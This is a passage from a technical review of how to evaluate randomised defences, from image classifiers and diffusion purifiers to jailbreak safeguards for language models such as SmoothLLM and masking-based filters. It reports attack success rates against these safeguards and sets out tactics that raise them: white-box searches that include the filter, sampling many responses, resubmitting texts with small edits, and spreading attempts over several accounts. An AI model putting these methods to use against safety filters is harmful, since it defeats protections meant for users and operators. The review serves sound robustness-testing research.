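where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Retraining moves the classifier's boundary to correct for the shift in the mean, and the share becomes

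Φ((1 − ε)/√(1 + σ²)) / Φ(1/√(1 + σ²))

The table shows this calculation for ε = 0.5 and σ = 1. Its last column gives the share of all inputs that the classifier labels correctly under attack.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Of those, correct under attack | Correct under attack, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
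| Noise and retraining | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retraining and a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Noise raises the survival rate in the third column, the measure Gao and colleagues use, but that rate covers only the inputs the classifier got right before the attack, and noise reduces their number. Over all inputs, the noisy classifier is right less often under attack than the undefended one. Retraining and voting restore accuracy and remove the apparent gain in robustness.

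Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with real images. They defended an Imagenette classifier with up to six of BaRT's transformations and attacked it before and after training it on transformed images. Training raised accuracy on unattacked images above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. The effect was similar but less complete with Gaussian noise. At high noise levels, attacks meant to produce a specific wrong label almost never worked before training and worked much more often afterwards.

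Gao and colleagues conclude that random pre-processing defences are "fundamentally flawed in their current form". That is a broad claim for a proof in a simple setting and experiments on two defences, but the argument is general. They accept that such defences can still hinder an attacker who knows little about the random changes and can make few queries. They also exempt randomised smoothing used to certify a verdict, where invariance is an advantage because a certificate requires the classifier to give the same answer on most altered copies.

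### How many draws?

The attacker's gradient and the classifier's verdict each depend on a number of draws, and Däubener and Fischer varied the two numbers separately. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, they attacked a classifier that samples part of its weights. Robust accuracy was 48.0% when the attacker used one draw, 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten. The average cosine between the attack's direction and the best direction for the classifier's own draws rose from 0.20 to 0.27, as their theory predicted. In some of their other models, extra draws soon stopped helping, and in one of these, going from 100 to 1,000 made very little difference.

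The number of classifier draws barely affected robust accuracy. A CIFAR-10 classifier that randomly switches off units had 47.2% robust accuracy with one draw and 47.0% when it averaged 100. The largest change was in a network trained on pictures of clothing, where robust accuracy rose from 44.7% to 48.0%. Its accuracy without an attack also rose, from 79.2% to 85.7%, so robust accuracy stayed at about 56% of that figure.

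Most of these attacks took only one gradient step, so the absolute figures probably overstate robustness. Attacks with 100 steps lowered accuracy further, and more draws per step still made them stronger. The clothing network's probabilities were often so close to 1 that the gradient nearly vanished. An attack on the raw scores worked better, so some of the network's apparent robustness did not come from randomness.

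### Diffusion-based purification

More recent work has concentrated on purification, which tries to clean an image before classifying it. A diffusion-based purifier adds random noise to the image, then removes it in many small steps using a type of image generator called a diffusion model. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. An older purifier, PixelDefend, was among the nine defences in the 2018 study, where its robust accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

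Diffusion purifiers are hard to test because an exact gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. The common shortcut is to compute the gradient as if the purifier returned the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared this shortcut across purifiers. The shortcut works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change an image, but much less well for diffusion models, which change even clean images substantially. A diffusion purifier that withstands an attack using this shortcut may therefore have done so only because the gradient was inaccurate, as happened with BaRT.

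Re-tests with better gradients have lowered the early estimates of robust accuracy. Liu and Wei's review cites one re-test that measured it at 45.83%. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion purifiers fell to 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under DiffBreak, an attack that Kassis and colleagues introduced in 2025.

The DiffBreak result of 0.0% comes from only 64 images, so the true accuracy could be as high as about 5%. The attack also makes smooth changes across the image instead of keeping each pixel within a fixed limit, so this result is not directly comparable with the 45.83%. *TARO* proposes a rival purifier that did substantially better in the same test, but other researchers need to confirm its advantage with attacks they design for it. *Keep It Real* (2025) criticises an earlier study for testing an improved purifier only with the attack that had broken its predecessor.

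The same problem has appeared in AI agents that work from screenshots. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested several defences on images of web-shop pages. The randomised defence GN-16 kept 39.6% robust accuracy when the attacker didn't know the defence, but only 12.1% (confidence interval 5.0–20.0%) when the attack took it into account. Robust accuracy with JPEG compression, which is deterministic, fell from 40.0% to 8.3%, so there is little sign that randomness helped. The attack averaged only two noise draws per step, so a stronger attack might lower the GN-16 figure further.

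Reliable testing remains difficult. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes a way to compute exact gradients with less memory, but still lists memory limits and unstable results from randomness as obstacles to evaluating purifiers.

### From pixels to tokens

The robustness figures for images can't be applied to text filters. Image tests usually limit how much each pixel can change, so that the attacked image looks the same to a person. Text has no equivalent limit, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request while changing ten can leave it intact.

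An attack on an image classifier can also change thousands of pixels slightly at every step, and a small change in the wrong direction is easy to undo. The smallest change to a text, however, replaces, adds or removes a whole token. Gao and colleagues found that many small steps can replace averaging, but a tester working with text has to decide on each replacement from noisy evidence, so the finding may not hold there.

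The closest case in the 2018 study is thermometer encoding, a deterministic defence that converts each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. Its developers had designed an attack for these discrete inputs, which left robust accuracy at 50%. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and found many adversarial examples that the first attack had missed. Robust accuracy fell to 0%, and from 80% to 30% for a version with adversarial training.

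Tokens are harder to approximate than thermometer codes, though. Neighbouring codes represent almost identical colours, and the attacker can still adjust the colour itself smoothly. Token numbers are not ordered by similarity, and a mixture of two tokens does not correspond to any text. A tester who relies on such mixtures risks following the gradient of a poor approximation, as the BaRT tests did.

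The argument about invariance also applies to text. If a filter gives every masked copy of a text the same score as the original, masking can't change its verdict, whatever an attacker has done to the text. But a filter trained on ordinary text may learn to ignore masking only on ordinary text, so masking could still disrupt a carefully tuned attack. Gao and colleagues suggest that future defences aim for random changes that affect the classifier's answers only on attacked inputs. The image experiments do not show whether text filters can achieve this.

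## Is attack success underestimated for language-model safeguards?

Researchers have re-tested far fewer randomised safeguards for language models than for image classifiers. The most direct evidence is the white-box test by Chen and colleagues, which randomised safeguards mostly withstood. Chen and colleagues are probably right that their attack missed some texts that would have defeated these safeguards, but neither their experiment nor later work establishes how many.

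### The white-box test

The test used 50 requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and three open models from 2023 and 2024. To find the 20 tokens it could add to each request, the attack ran the model and its safeguard together. The researchers counted a request as resisted if the model's response contained any of ten refusal phrases.

One of the four deterministic safeguards blocks text that looks statistically improbable, and the other three add safety-related text to the prompt. Two of the three randomised safeguards alter about a quarter of the tokens, then use a second language model to repair the text before it reaches the main model. The third, SmoothLLM, changes characters at random. The table shows the share of requests that each model resisted.

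| Safeguard | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four deterministic safeguards | 0% | 0–2% | 0% |
| Random token substitution, then repair | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Random masking, then repair | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | 62% | 68% | 64% |

This difference is too large to be due to chance. With 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval is about 69–91% for a result of 82%, and 0% to about 7% for a result of 0%.

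Chen and colleagues also ran a black-box version of the attack, which searched for texts against the undefended model and then tried them on the defended one. Models with deterministic safeguards resisted 70–100% of these texts, and those with the two repair-based safeguards resisted 86–100%. Knowledge of the safeguard therefore made the attack succeed almost every time against deterministic safeguards, but lowered resistance by at most 20 percentage points for repair-based ones. Either the randomness removes most of the texts that would work, or it stops the search from finding them.

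The list of refusal phrases makes all these figures less certain. A response with none of the phrases counts as a successful attack even if it is harmless. In one example from the paper, the repair step changed a request about how to "hack into" a corporate network into one about how to "log into" it, and the model answered the harmless version, which would count as a successful attack. A response can also contain a refusal phrase and still give harmful information, and it would then count as a failed attack.

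A language-model judge would not necessarily be better. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on randomness in attack tests, cites a study by Schwinn and colleagues in which such judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on adversarial cases.

### Can 20 tokens change what a request means?

Chen and colleagues argue that 20 tokens can change how a whole request reads. Their example is a harmful request followed by an instruction to refuse and explain the danger, a combination that a filter could reasonably treat as harmless. They also report that their masking-based filter classified a harmful request as safe when an instruction not to answer followed it. Masking a quarter of the tokens leaves about 15 of the 20 in place, so the meaning of such an addition will often survive. If most requests have additions like this, a filter should not resist 80% of them.

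However, Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it also draws a harmful response. A request that includes an instruction to refuse may pass the filter, but the model will then probably refuse. Chen and colleagues' test would count that refusal as resistance, so these examples are compatible with the high figures in the table. The filter may not even have made a mistake, since the researchers accept that such a request may reasonably count as benign.

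Showing that attack success is underestimated would require finding added tokens that make the filter classify the request as harmless while the main model still gives a harmful answer. This could happen if the two models interpret the text differently, or if the filter scores an altered copy while the main model receives the original. Some such additions probably exist. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ different 20-token additions, and a search can try only a tiny fraction of them, but this count doesn't show how many would work.

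### Does the randomness protect the model?

There is also good reason to think that some of the protection is real, because automated searches often produce strange strings that stop working if a few tokens change. If a safeguard leaves each token unchanged with probability 0.75, a 20-token string survives intact in only 0.3% of draws. A string that works only when intact would therefore almost always fail, however accurately the tester measured its success. The strength of the protection depends on whether there are strings that still work after some tokens change, and on how hard they are to find.

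Chen and colleagues designed their attack for deterministic safeguards, and report that it did not converge reliably within 1,000 steps when a safeguard was heavily randomised. This suggests that the attack was poorly suited to testing heavily randomised safeguards. They also warn against reading the table as a ranking of safeguards. The masking safeguard resisted more attacks than SmoothLLM on all three models, but they think this is because it introduces more randomness and is harder to test.

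Another possible explanation is the repair step, which rewrites damaged text into more ordinary language and could remove a strange string even if the tester had searched perfectly. SmoothLLM has no such step in this comparison, so its lower scores could reflect weaker protection as well as less obstruction of the tester's search. Running the repair model without the random changes would help to separate these effects, but the published results do not include that test.

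The attack chose between candidate texts by comparing their scores and did not use gradients, so misleading gradients cannot explain its failure. Noise makes such a ranking unreliable. The result is therefore evidence that randomness can obstruct searches in general, not only those that use gradients. To overcome the noise, a tester would need to score promising candidates over more draws, not just obtain better gradients. The description of the attack does not mention averaging scores over draws, so a re-test that did so could find much higher success rates, as happened with some randomised image classifiers.

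### Gradients can mislead without randomness

Chen and colleagues also tested which features of their attack mattered, using Llama-3-8B with the deterministic filter that blocks improbable text. They changed one feature at a time and ran each test with three random seeds. The table gives attack success rates on the same 50 requests.

| Version of the attack | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
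| Reference version | 90% | 88% | 86% | 88.0% |
| Gradients help choose the tokens | 42% | 82% | 4% | 42.7% |
| Every search starts from the same text | 46% | 32% | 30% | 36.0% |
| The final test may split the text into different tokens | 16% | 4% | 8% | 9.3% |
| The search leaves out the filter | 2% | 0% | 22% | 8.0% |

Restoring gradients cut the mean success rate by more than half, even though the filter used no random numbers. The researchers note that many practical safeguards contain steps with no usable derivative, so gradients are a poor guide to which tokens to try. The problem described earlier, of using a local slope to predict the effect of replacing a whole token, also applies.

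The average effect is less certain than the paper's confidence interval suggests. Chen and colleagues estimate that using gradients led to a loss of 45.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 36.7–53.3 calculated by resampling the requests. But the loss was 48 points with one seed, 6 with another and 82 with the third. The requests within each seed were also linked, because each search started from the result of the previous one. A t-test that treats the three seeds as three observations gives a p-value of about 0.18. Gradients clearly did badly with one seed, but three seeds are too few to tell how large the loss usually is.

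The last two rows of the table are more consistent across seeds and show simpler ways to underestimate attack success. A tester who left the filter out of the search, or let the same text become different tokens in the final test, would have missed about nine in ten of the successes that the reference version found. A larger search budget also raised the success rate. The full attack, which could run for up to five times as many steps, succeeded on 99.3% of requests. A low success rate against a randomised safeguard could come from any of these problems as well as from the randomness.

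Some defences may obstruct searches without adding noise to the input. *Snare* (2026) describes one, TrapSuffix, which may work by leading searches into dead ends that look promising. A gradient-based attack on Qwen-2.5-7B never succeeded, even with access to the defence's trap texts and 4,000 steps. Extra steps did not bring steady progress, which suggests that the search was stuck. A successful text may still exist, and a search that chose its candidates differently might have found one.

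### What other attacks found

Several groups have tested SmoothLLM, so it provides the clearest comparison between kinds of attack. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tested two kinds of attack on Vicuna-7B with requests from AdvBench: strings found by a search, and natural-sounding prompts written by a second language model. Without a safeguard, the strings succeeded 95.2% of the time and the natural-sounding prompts 98%. The table combines the paper's results for SmoothLLM with the white-box result from Chen and colleagues.

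| Attack on Vicuna-7B with SmoothLLM | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Strings found against the undefended model | 8.6% |
| Strings found against the defended model, by Chen and colleagues | 38% |
| Natural-sounding prompts written against the undefended model | 52% |
| Natural-sounding prompts written against the defended model | 60% |

A tester who used only the white-box search would conclude that SmoothLLM stops more than nine attempts in ten. The black-box attack with natural-sounding prompts had less information but succeeded far more often, which suggests that the white-box figure understates how vulnerable the system is to attacks in general. The gap between the two success rates doesn't measure how much the search missed, because the natural-sounding prompts had no 20-token limit and the two studies may have used different settings and judges.

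The gap was smaller on other models. When the second language model wrote its prompts against SmoothLLM directly, they succeeded 8% of the time on Llama-2-7B (compared with 12% for prompts of the same kind without a safeguard), 28% on Qwen2.5-7B (compared with 32%) and 40% on GPT-3.5-turbo (compared with 56%). SmoothLLM gave Qwen2.5 little protection against this attack, although random character changes had greatly weakened the strange strings on Vicuna.

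*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* includes no white-box attack on its own defence because the defence is not differentiable. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), a study of SmoothLLM, also notes that random character changes make gradient-based attacks difficult. These difficulties justify avoiding gradients but not skipping white-box testing, since an attack can use the complete system without a derivative. The attack by Chen and colleagues did this and got 32–38% of requests past SmoothLLM.

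An earlier adaptive attack on SmoothLLM found no weakness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of a gradient-based string attack to below 1%. Its adaptive test searched for strings against a substitute model, then tried them on SmoothLLM, where they worked no better than strings found against an undefended model. The defence may work, or the substitute may have been a poor guide, as the imitation networks were in the BaRT tests. The higher success rate from a direct search favours the second explanation, though differences between the experiments may account for some of the gap.

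Chen and colleagues found an even larger difference with a long, natural-looking attack designed by people. On Vicuna, this attack succeeded on 34% of requests with no safeguard, 84% when the safeguard substituted random tokens and 70% when it masked them, so the randomised safeguards appeared to make the model less secure. The refusal-phrase list may have exaggerated this effect by counting harmless answers to altered requests as successes. On Llama-3, the attack succeeded on 14% of requests without a safeguard, and on 27% and 31% with the two safeguards. On Llama-2 it never succeeded.

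These results weaken the claim that random changes protect models against attacks in general. They do not show what the best 20-token attack could achieve, because the human-designed attack was much longer.

### A recent test of a reasoning guard

White-box tests of guards that write out their reasoning are rarer, and they face the gradient problems described earlier. For example, *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a guard that checks each step of another model's reasoning for signs of tampering, and tests it with a gradient-based attack. The attack had access to the guard and could add tokens to the reasoning that the guard was checking. It counted as successful only if the tampering remained and the guard called the result benign.

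The attack succeeded in 1.1% of cases with 16 added tokens and 2.2% with 32. Its success rates were 33.3–45.6 percentage points higher against the same underlying models before they were trained for this task. The low figures are more credible because the attack could find failures in these similar models. But the training may have changed how much the verdict depends on written reasoning. If so, gradients that treat it as fixed text could miss the changes that matter most. A search that scored complete texts over several draws would be a better check of the trained guard.

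The test also provides little evidence about input noise, because the guard protects mainly through step-by-step checking. The randomised safeguards that Chen and colleagues tested remain the closest case, but the models behind them are small and old by current standards. Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded on 12–38% of requests by the refusal-phrase measure. The best possible 20-token attack might do only slightly better, or it might approach the 98–100% success rate seen with deterministic safeguards. None of these 2025 and 2026 tests narrows that range, so the size of the underestimate is unknown.

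## How should attack success be measured when the filter is random?

A harmful text that passes a randomised filter once may be blocked the next time, when the filter draws different random numbers, so a success rate depends on how the tester counts. Sharad and colleagues point out that such a classifier therefore has no fixed set of successful attacks. A tester can instead estimate how likely each text is to get through.

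### Draws, decision rules and attempts

That likelihood can mean three different things:

- One-draw success is the probability, p, that the text passes when the filter runs once.
- Deployed success is the probability, r, that it passes the decision rule the operator actually uses, such as a majority vote.
- Success in k attempts is the probability that at least one of k submissions passes. If every submission gets fresh random numbers, this is 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

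Suppose a filter flags a text on 90% of draws and the draws are independent. On one draw, the text passes 10% of the time. If the operator takes a majority vote of 11 draws, the text passes only when at least six of them let it through. The probability of this is

Σ C(11, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9¹¹⁻ʲ, summed from j = 6 to 11,

where C(11, j) is the number of ways to choose j draws out of 11. The sum is about 0.03%. If the filter uses a single draw and the attacker submits the text 22 times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%.

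The table repeats the calculation for a text that passes more rarely and one that passes more often.

| One draw | Majority of 11 draws | At least once in 22 one-draw attempts | At least once in 22 majority-vote attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Under 0.0001% | 20% | Under 0.0001% |
| 10% | 0.03% | 90% | 0.65% |
| 60% | 75% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Voting requires 11 filter runs per message. It protects against texts that pass a single run less than half the time, but it makes texts that pass more than half the time even more likely to get through.

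Testers usually report a success rate averaged over many texts, but the average rate for one attempt does not determine the average rate for k attempts. Suppose one filter passes each of 100 harmful texts 10% of the time, while another always passes ten of them and never passes the rest. Both have a 10% success rate for one attempt. After 22 attempts per text, the rate is about 90% for the first filter and still 10% for the second. The tester therefore has to calculate the k-attempt rate for each text before averaging.

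If a text passes c of n draws, an unbiased estimate of its success in k one-draw attempts, for k up to n, is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k draws that contain at least one pass. With 5 passes in 100 draws and k = 22, it is 72%. Using the observed 5% as p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 68%, and this method underestimates on average.

An attack on the whole system succeeds only if the main model also responds harmfully. With an input filter, the chance of success is the chance that the prompt passes multiplied by the chance that the model then responds harmfully. If these are 10% and 30%, each attempt has a 3% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 22 attempts succeeds is 49%.

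With an output filter, multiplying the overall rate of harmful responses by the filter's overall pass rate can give a badly wrong estimate of attack success. Suppose the model refuses 70% of the time and responds harmfully the other 30%, and the filter passes every refusal but only 10% of the harmful responses. The filter passes 73% of all responses, and 73% of 30% is about 22%, but the true success rate is 3%. To avoid this error, the tester has to run the filter on the same response that the judge scores for harm.

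### Stored verdicts, fixed seeds and attempt limits

The formula for k attempts assumes that the filter draws fresh random numbers every time. An operator can prevent new draws for repeated text by storing each verdict and returning it whenever the same text comes back. The text in the example then has a 10% chance of passing, however often the attacker submits it. But if it passes, it passes every time, and the attacker can reuse or share it. A trivial edit, such as an extra space, may also count as a new text and get a new verdict. If 22 such variants each have an independent 10% chance of passing, the attacker again has about a 90% chance that at least one gets through.

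Sharad and colleagues exclude this tactic from their success rate. Their formal game allows only one attacked version of each starting image and caps total submissions. This sensibly defines one-draw success, but a test of a deployed filter should allow whatever resubmissions and small edits a real user could make.

A fixed seed makes the filter deterministic because the software produces the same random numbers on every run. Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on a smoothed image classifier. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, split the results into groups of n and took a majority vote in each group. As the number of attempts grew, the share of images that the randomised version got right every time fell, even with 100 copies per vote. The share stayed level for the fixed-seed version because repeating an input never changed its answer.

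Lucas and colleagues note that fixing the seed invalidates the smoothing certificate if the attacker knows the seed, because the attacker can then tailor an input to that particular noise. In their test, a standard gradient attack did about equally well with and without a fixed seed once each vote used at least five copies. A stronger attack might have exploited the known noise better.

Keeping the seed secret helps only if users cannot work it out. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a defence may rely on a secret that is easy to replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system. Fresh random numbers meet this standard, but a single fixed noise pattern added to the classifier's output does not, because an attacker can recover the pattern by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

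Attempt limits reduce k. With a 10% chance per attempt, a limit of five attempts gives the attacker a 41% chance of at least one pass, and locking the account after three flags lowers this to 27%. These limits usually apply per account, so someone with five accounts and five attempts on each has a 93% chance. A tester who doesn't know how many attempts an attacker will get can report success at several values of k.

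### Counting more than one response

The same choice arises when the main model is random and there is no filter. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) studied tests that generate a single "greedy" response, at temperature 0, for each attacked prompt. They used the first 100 requests in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, to run five existing attacks on four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the models had extra protection against attacks. StrongREJECT, a judge model, scored each response for harm from 0 to 1, and an attack counted as successful if any response scored above 0.5.

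Sampling many responses raised measured attack success by up to 37 percentage points at equal compute. Sampling more leaves the attacker less compute for improving the prompt, but the trade is worthwhile because one step of prompt search took 35 to 392 times as much compute as sampling one more response.

The next table averages the study's results over the five attacks. It compares numbers of responses, not equal amounts of compute.

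| Model | Success with 1 response | Success with 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B with the Circuit Breakers defence | 2% | 8% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 4% | 22% |

Robustness looked too high because the tests stopped at one response. Greedy generation was not the main problem, since single greedy responses were harmful 16.4% of the time across the experiments and single sampled responses 14.1%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

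The number of responses also changed which model looked safer. With one response per request, one gradient-based attack succeeded on 25% of requests to Gemma and 32% of requests to Llama 3.1. With 50 responses per request, it succeeded on 73% and 65%. If every request to Gemma had had the same 25% chance of success per response, the attack would have succeeded at least once on virtually all of them. It succeeded on only 73%, so the risk must have varied widely between requests.

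Some of the success had little to do with the attacks. When Beyer and colleagues sent unaltered requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 12% drew a harmful response on one try, 44% did so at least once in 100 tries and 61% at least once in 1,000. A fair test compares the attack with this baseline at the same number of responses, so that the effect of resampling isn't mistaken for the effect of the attack. The judge also labelled some harmless responses as harmful, but most of the increase remained after correcting for this.

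None of these experiments included a separate filter, so the 37-point figure does not apply to randomised filters. If a deterministic input filter blocks a prompt, sampling 50 responses does not help the attacker, because the prompt never reaches the model. Sampling more responses can help against an output filter, because the filter may miss one of them.

When the model and the filter are both random, a tester can separate their effects by saving the model's responses. Running the filter 20 times on each of 50 saved responses shows how much its verdict varies on the same text. Comparing pass rates across the harmful responses then shows how much the result depends on which response the model produced.

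### Does success level off?

Researchers have published several checks, mostly for image classifiers, for whether an attack failed because the filter is strong or because the search was weak. Published advice has not prevented flawed evaluations. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) cites 13 defences that appeared after the 2019 guidelines and still had them.

One check is to keep doubling the number of random draws used to estimate each gradient, or to score each candidate, until attack success stops rising. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a similar doubling test for the number of search steps. A tester should vary both, because noise can slow a search without stopping it, and with a fixed number of steps that slowdown would look like robustness. Sharad and colleagues found that white-box attacks defeated all three of their randomised image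 defences, but needed more steps or larger changes to the image as the randomness increased.

Pintor and colleagues warn that an attack's search may be unfinished if the lowest loss found so far fell by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps. With a random filter, the lowest of many noisy losses can keep falling through luck alone, so the warning can be false. The test works better on losses averaged over enough draws to make the noise small.

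Measured success can also level off too low, because extra draws do not correct a biased gradient. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) examined defences that combine several classifiers at random, and found that even existing attacks adapted to such defences made them look too robust. A new algorithm designed for these ensembles broke a published defence.

### Searching without gradients

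A tester can look for gradient masking by comparing a gradient-based attack with a search that ignores gradients. Athalye and colleagues consider it a warning sign if even random sampling finds failures when gradient attacks find none. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises comparing the attacks on each test case, because two attacks can have similar average success rates but succeed on different inputs.

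Lucas and colleagues developed a more systematic version for deterministic defences, or for fixed-seed copies of random ones. It restricts the search to between one and six directions around an image, tests a regular grid of points, and compares this with random sampling and a gradient attack in the same small region. On an undefended classifier, the gradient attack with ten starting points found every image that any method could break. On a deterministic defence known to mask gradients, it found only 86% of such images, while the grid found 95%. All three methods search only a tiny part of the space, so they may miss failures elsewhere.

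A text has no equivalent grid, but a tester could try every replacement of a single token. For a 20-token message and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that means testing about a million texts. Replacing any two tokens gives about 475 billion, so an exhaustive search soon becomes impractical.

Comparing gradient and gradient-free attacks is less informative for randomised text filters than for ordinary image classifiers. According to the 2019 guidance, randomised models were the most common kind on which existing gradient-free attacks failed, so if both attacks fail, noise may be the cause in both cases. On text, a gradient-free attack can also beat a gradient attack when the filter isn't random, although the gradient attack should normally do better, as Chen and colleagues' test of a deterministic filter showed. A better result from a gradient-free attack on text is a good reason to distrust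 the gradient attack, but it does not show that randomness caused the problem.

Any failures that random sampling finds also need re-scoring, because some of the sampled texts will pass by luck.

### Removing the noise

Another check is to attack the noise-free base classifier, then run the texts that fool it through the randomised filter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends attacking a similar undefended model and trying the resulting inputs on the defended one. Lucas and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a randomised defence should also evaluate a deterministic copy of it.

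If the attack fails on the base classifier, either the attack is faulty or the base classifier is already robust, and the randomness may have contributed little. If the attack texts fool both the base classifier and the randomised filter, the randomness gives no protection against them. If they fool only the base classifier, the result is harder to interpret. The random changes may have destroyed fragile texts, or a search that accounted for the noise might have found sturdier ones. Pintor and colleagues treat this mismatch as a warning that the attack was not properly adapted to the defence.

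Lucas and colleagues ran an intermediate test on DiffPure, a diffusion purifier for images, by restoring its randomness a little at a time. Robust accuracy was 67% when the purifier always used the same noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 88% with three patterns or with fresh noise every time. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising rather than the randomness.

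Part of the 21-point rise in robust accuracy may instead have come from the attack coping badly with changing noise. An attacker could average over two or three known patterns almost as easily as handle one, and later re-tests of diffusion purifiers found much lower robust accuracy. The experiment cannot separate this weakness in the attack from a real benefit of having to fool several patterns with one image.

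### Removing the limit on changes

An attack with no limit on how much it can change the input should always succeed, because it can turn the input into something the classifier treats differently. Athalye and colleagues and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) both treat failure as a sign that the attack is not working properly. Pintor and colleagues use such failures to detect searches that get stuck in flat regions, where no small step improves the loss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends plotting success against the size of the allowed change, since allowing a larger change should never make an attack less successful.

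For a text filter, unlimited changes would let the search replace a harmful request with "What time is it?", which any useful filter should pass nearly every time. A search that still can't get any text through is broken. Success shows only that the search can lower the filter's score when changes are unlimited, and it may still fail when limited to 20 tokens.

The check is harder to interpret for a whole system, because an attack succeeds only if it passes the filter and makes the main model respond harmfully. A harmless question passes the filter but does not count as a success. There may be no text that meets both conditions, so a success rate below 100% would not prove that the search had failed.

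### Planting a known failure

A more direct way to judge a search is to plant a known failure and check whether the search finds it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggested trying new attacks on deliberately broken models. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a standard test for image classifiers.

The test keeps most of the defended classifier but replaces its last layer. For each image, the tester makes slightly altered copies well inside the limit on pixel changes and more heavily altered copies exactly at the limit, then trains the new layer to separate the two groups perfectly. The original image belongs with the slightly altered copies, so every copy at the limit contains a permitted change that alters the verdict. The tester then runs the original attack and records how often it finds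 such a change.

Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of the images. They applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 failed. One attack found a planted failure only 4% of the time because a coding error changed the classifier's behaviour during the attack. After the researchers fixed the error and allowed more steps, the attack found the planted failure every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

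Some of the defences used a detector to reject attacked inputs, much as a safety filter screens a main model. An attack on these defences has to pass two versions of the test. Both require an input that changes the verdict, but it must avoid triggering the detector in one version and trigger it in the other. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but is unlikely to pass both. One published attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. An attack that took the detector into account scored 99%, and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%. This check matters for language-model safeguards too, since Chen and colleagues' attack lost most of its successes when its search left out the filter.

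The test wrongly passed two of the 13 evaluations. In one, the attack worked but the evaluators had used it with the wrong labels. The test could not detect this mistake because its planted classifier starts with every label correct. In the other, the planted failures were so common that random guessing found them more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend setting the difficulty by starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If random guessing then does nearly as well, the attack's success is weak evidence of its strength.

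Four improved attacks failed the test but still broke the defences they were aimed at, so a failing score doesn't mean that an attack is useless. An attack with a perfect score could still miss failures in the original classifier, where they may be rarer or harder to reach.

A tester would need to adapt the method for a randomised text filter. The planted text must pass the filter on most fresh draws, or the search may miss it by chance. Nearby texts must also have scores that guide the search towards it. A secret phrase that makes the filter pass anything would be a poor choice, because the scores would not guide the search until it had found the whole phrase, and even a strong search would probably fail.

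### Re-scoring on fresh draws

The checks so far look for failures that a test missed, but a randomised filter can also produce false successes, because a search that tries many texts will keep some that passed by luck. The remedy is to rerun the filter on each apparently successful text, unchanged, with new random numbers and report only the new results. Sharad and colleagues, for example, averaged accuracy on attacked images over 200 runs.

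This matters most for tools that save the best candidate found during a search. Pintor and colleagues found that several widely used attack programs returned the last candidate even if an earlier one had succeeded, and they recommended returning the best one instead. That is clearly better for a deterministic classifier, but with a random filter the tester should also re-score the candidate before counting it as a success.

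The new draws also give a confidence interval. The Clopper–Pearson method calculates it from the number of passes in independent draws, without using a normal approximation. If a text passes 10 of 100 new draws, the 95% interval for its chance of passing a single draw is about 5–18%. The corresponding interval for its chance of passing at least once in 22 attempts is 67–99%.

A text that never passes in testing can still be a risk. After 100 fresh draws with no passes, the 95% upper bound on its chance of passing on a single draw is 3.0%. At that bound, the chance of at least one pass in 22 attempts would be 48%. Lowering that 48% to 5% would take about 1,300 draws without a pass.

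An interval for the overall success rate also has to allow for the choice of test texts. Suppose 30 of 100 texts always pass and the other 70 never do, and the tester runs each text 100 times. The tester has still sampled only 100 texts, so the correct 95% interval is about 21–40%. Treating the 10,000 verdicts as independent would wrongly give a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. In general, the tester can calculate the interval by resampling whole texts, keeping each text's draws together.

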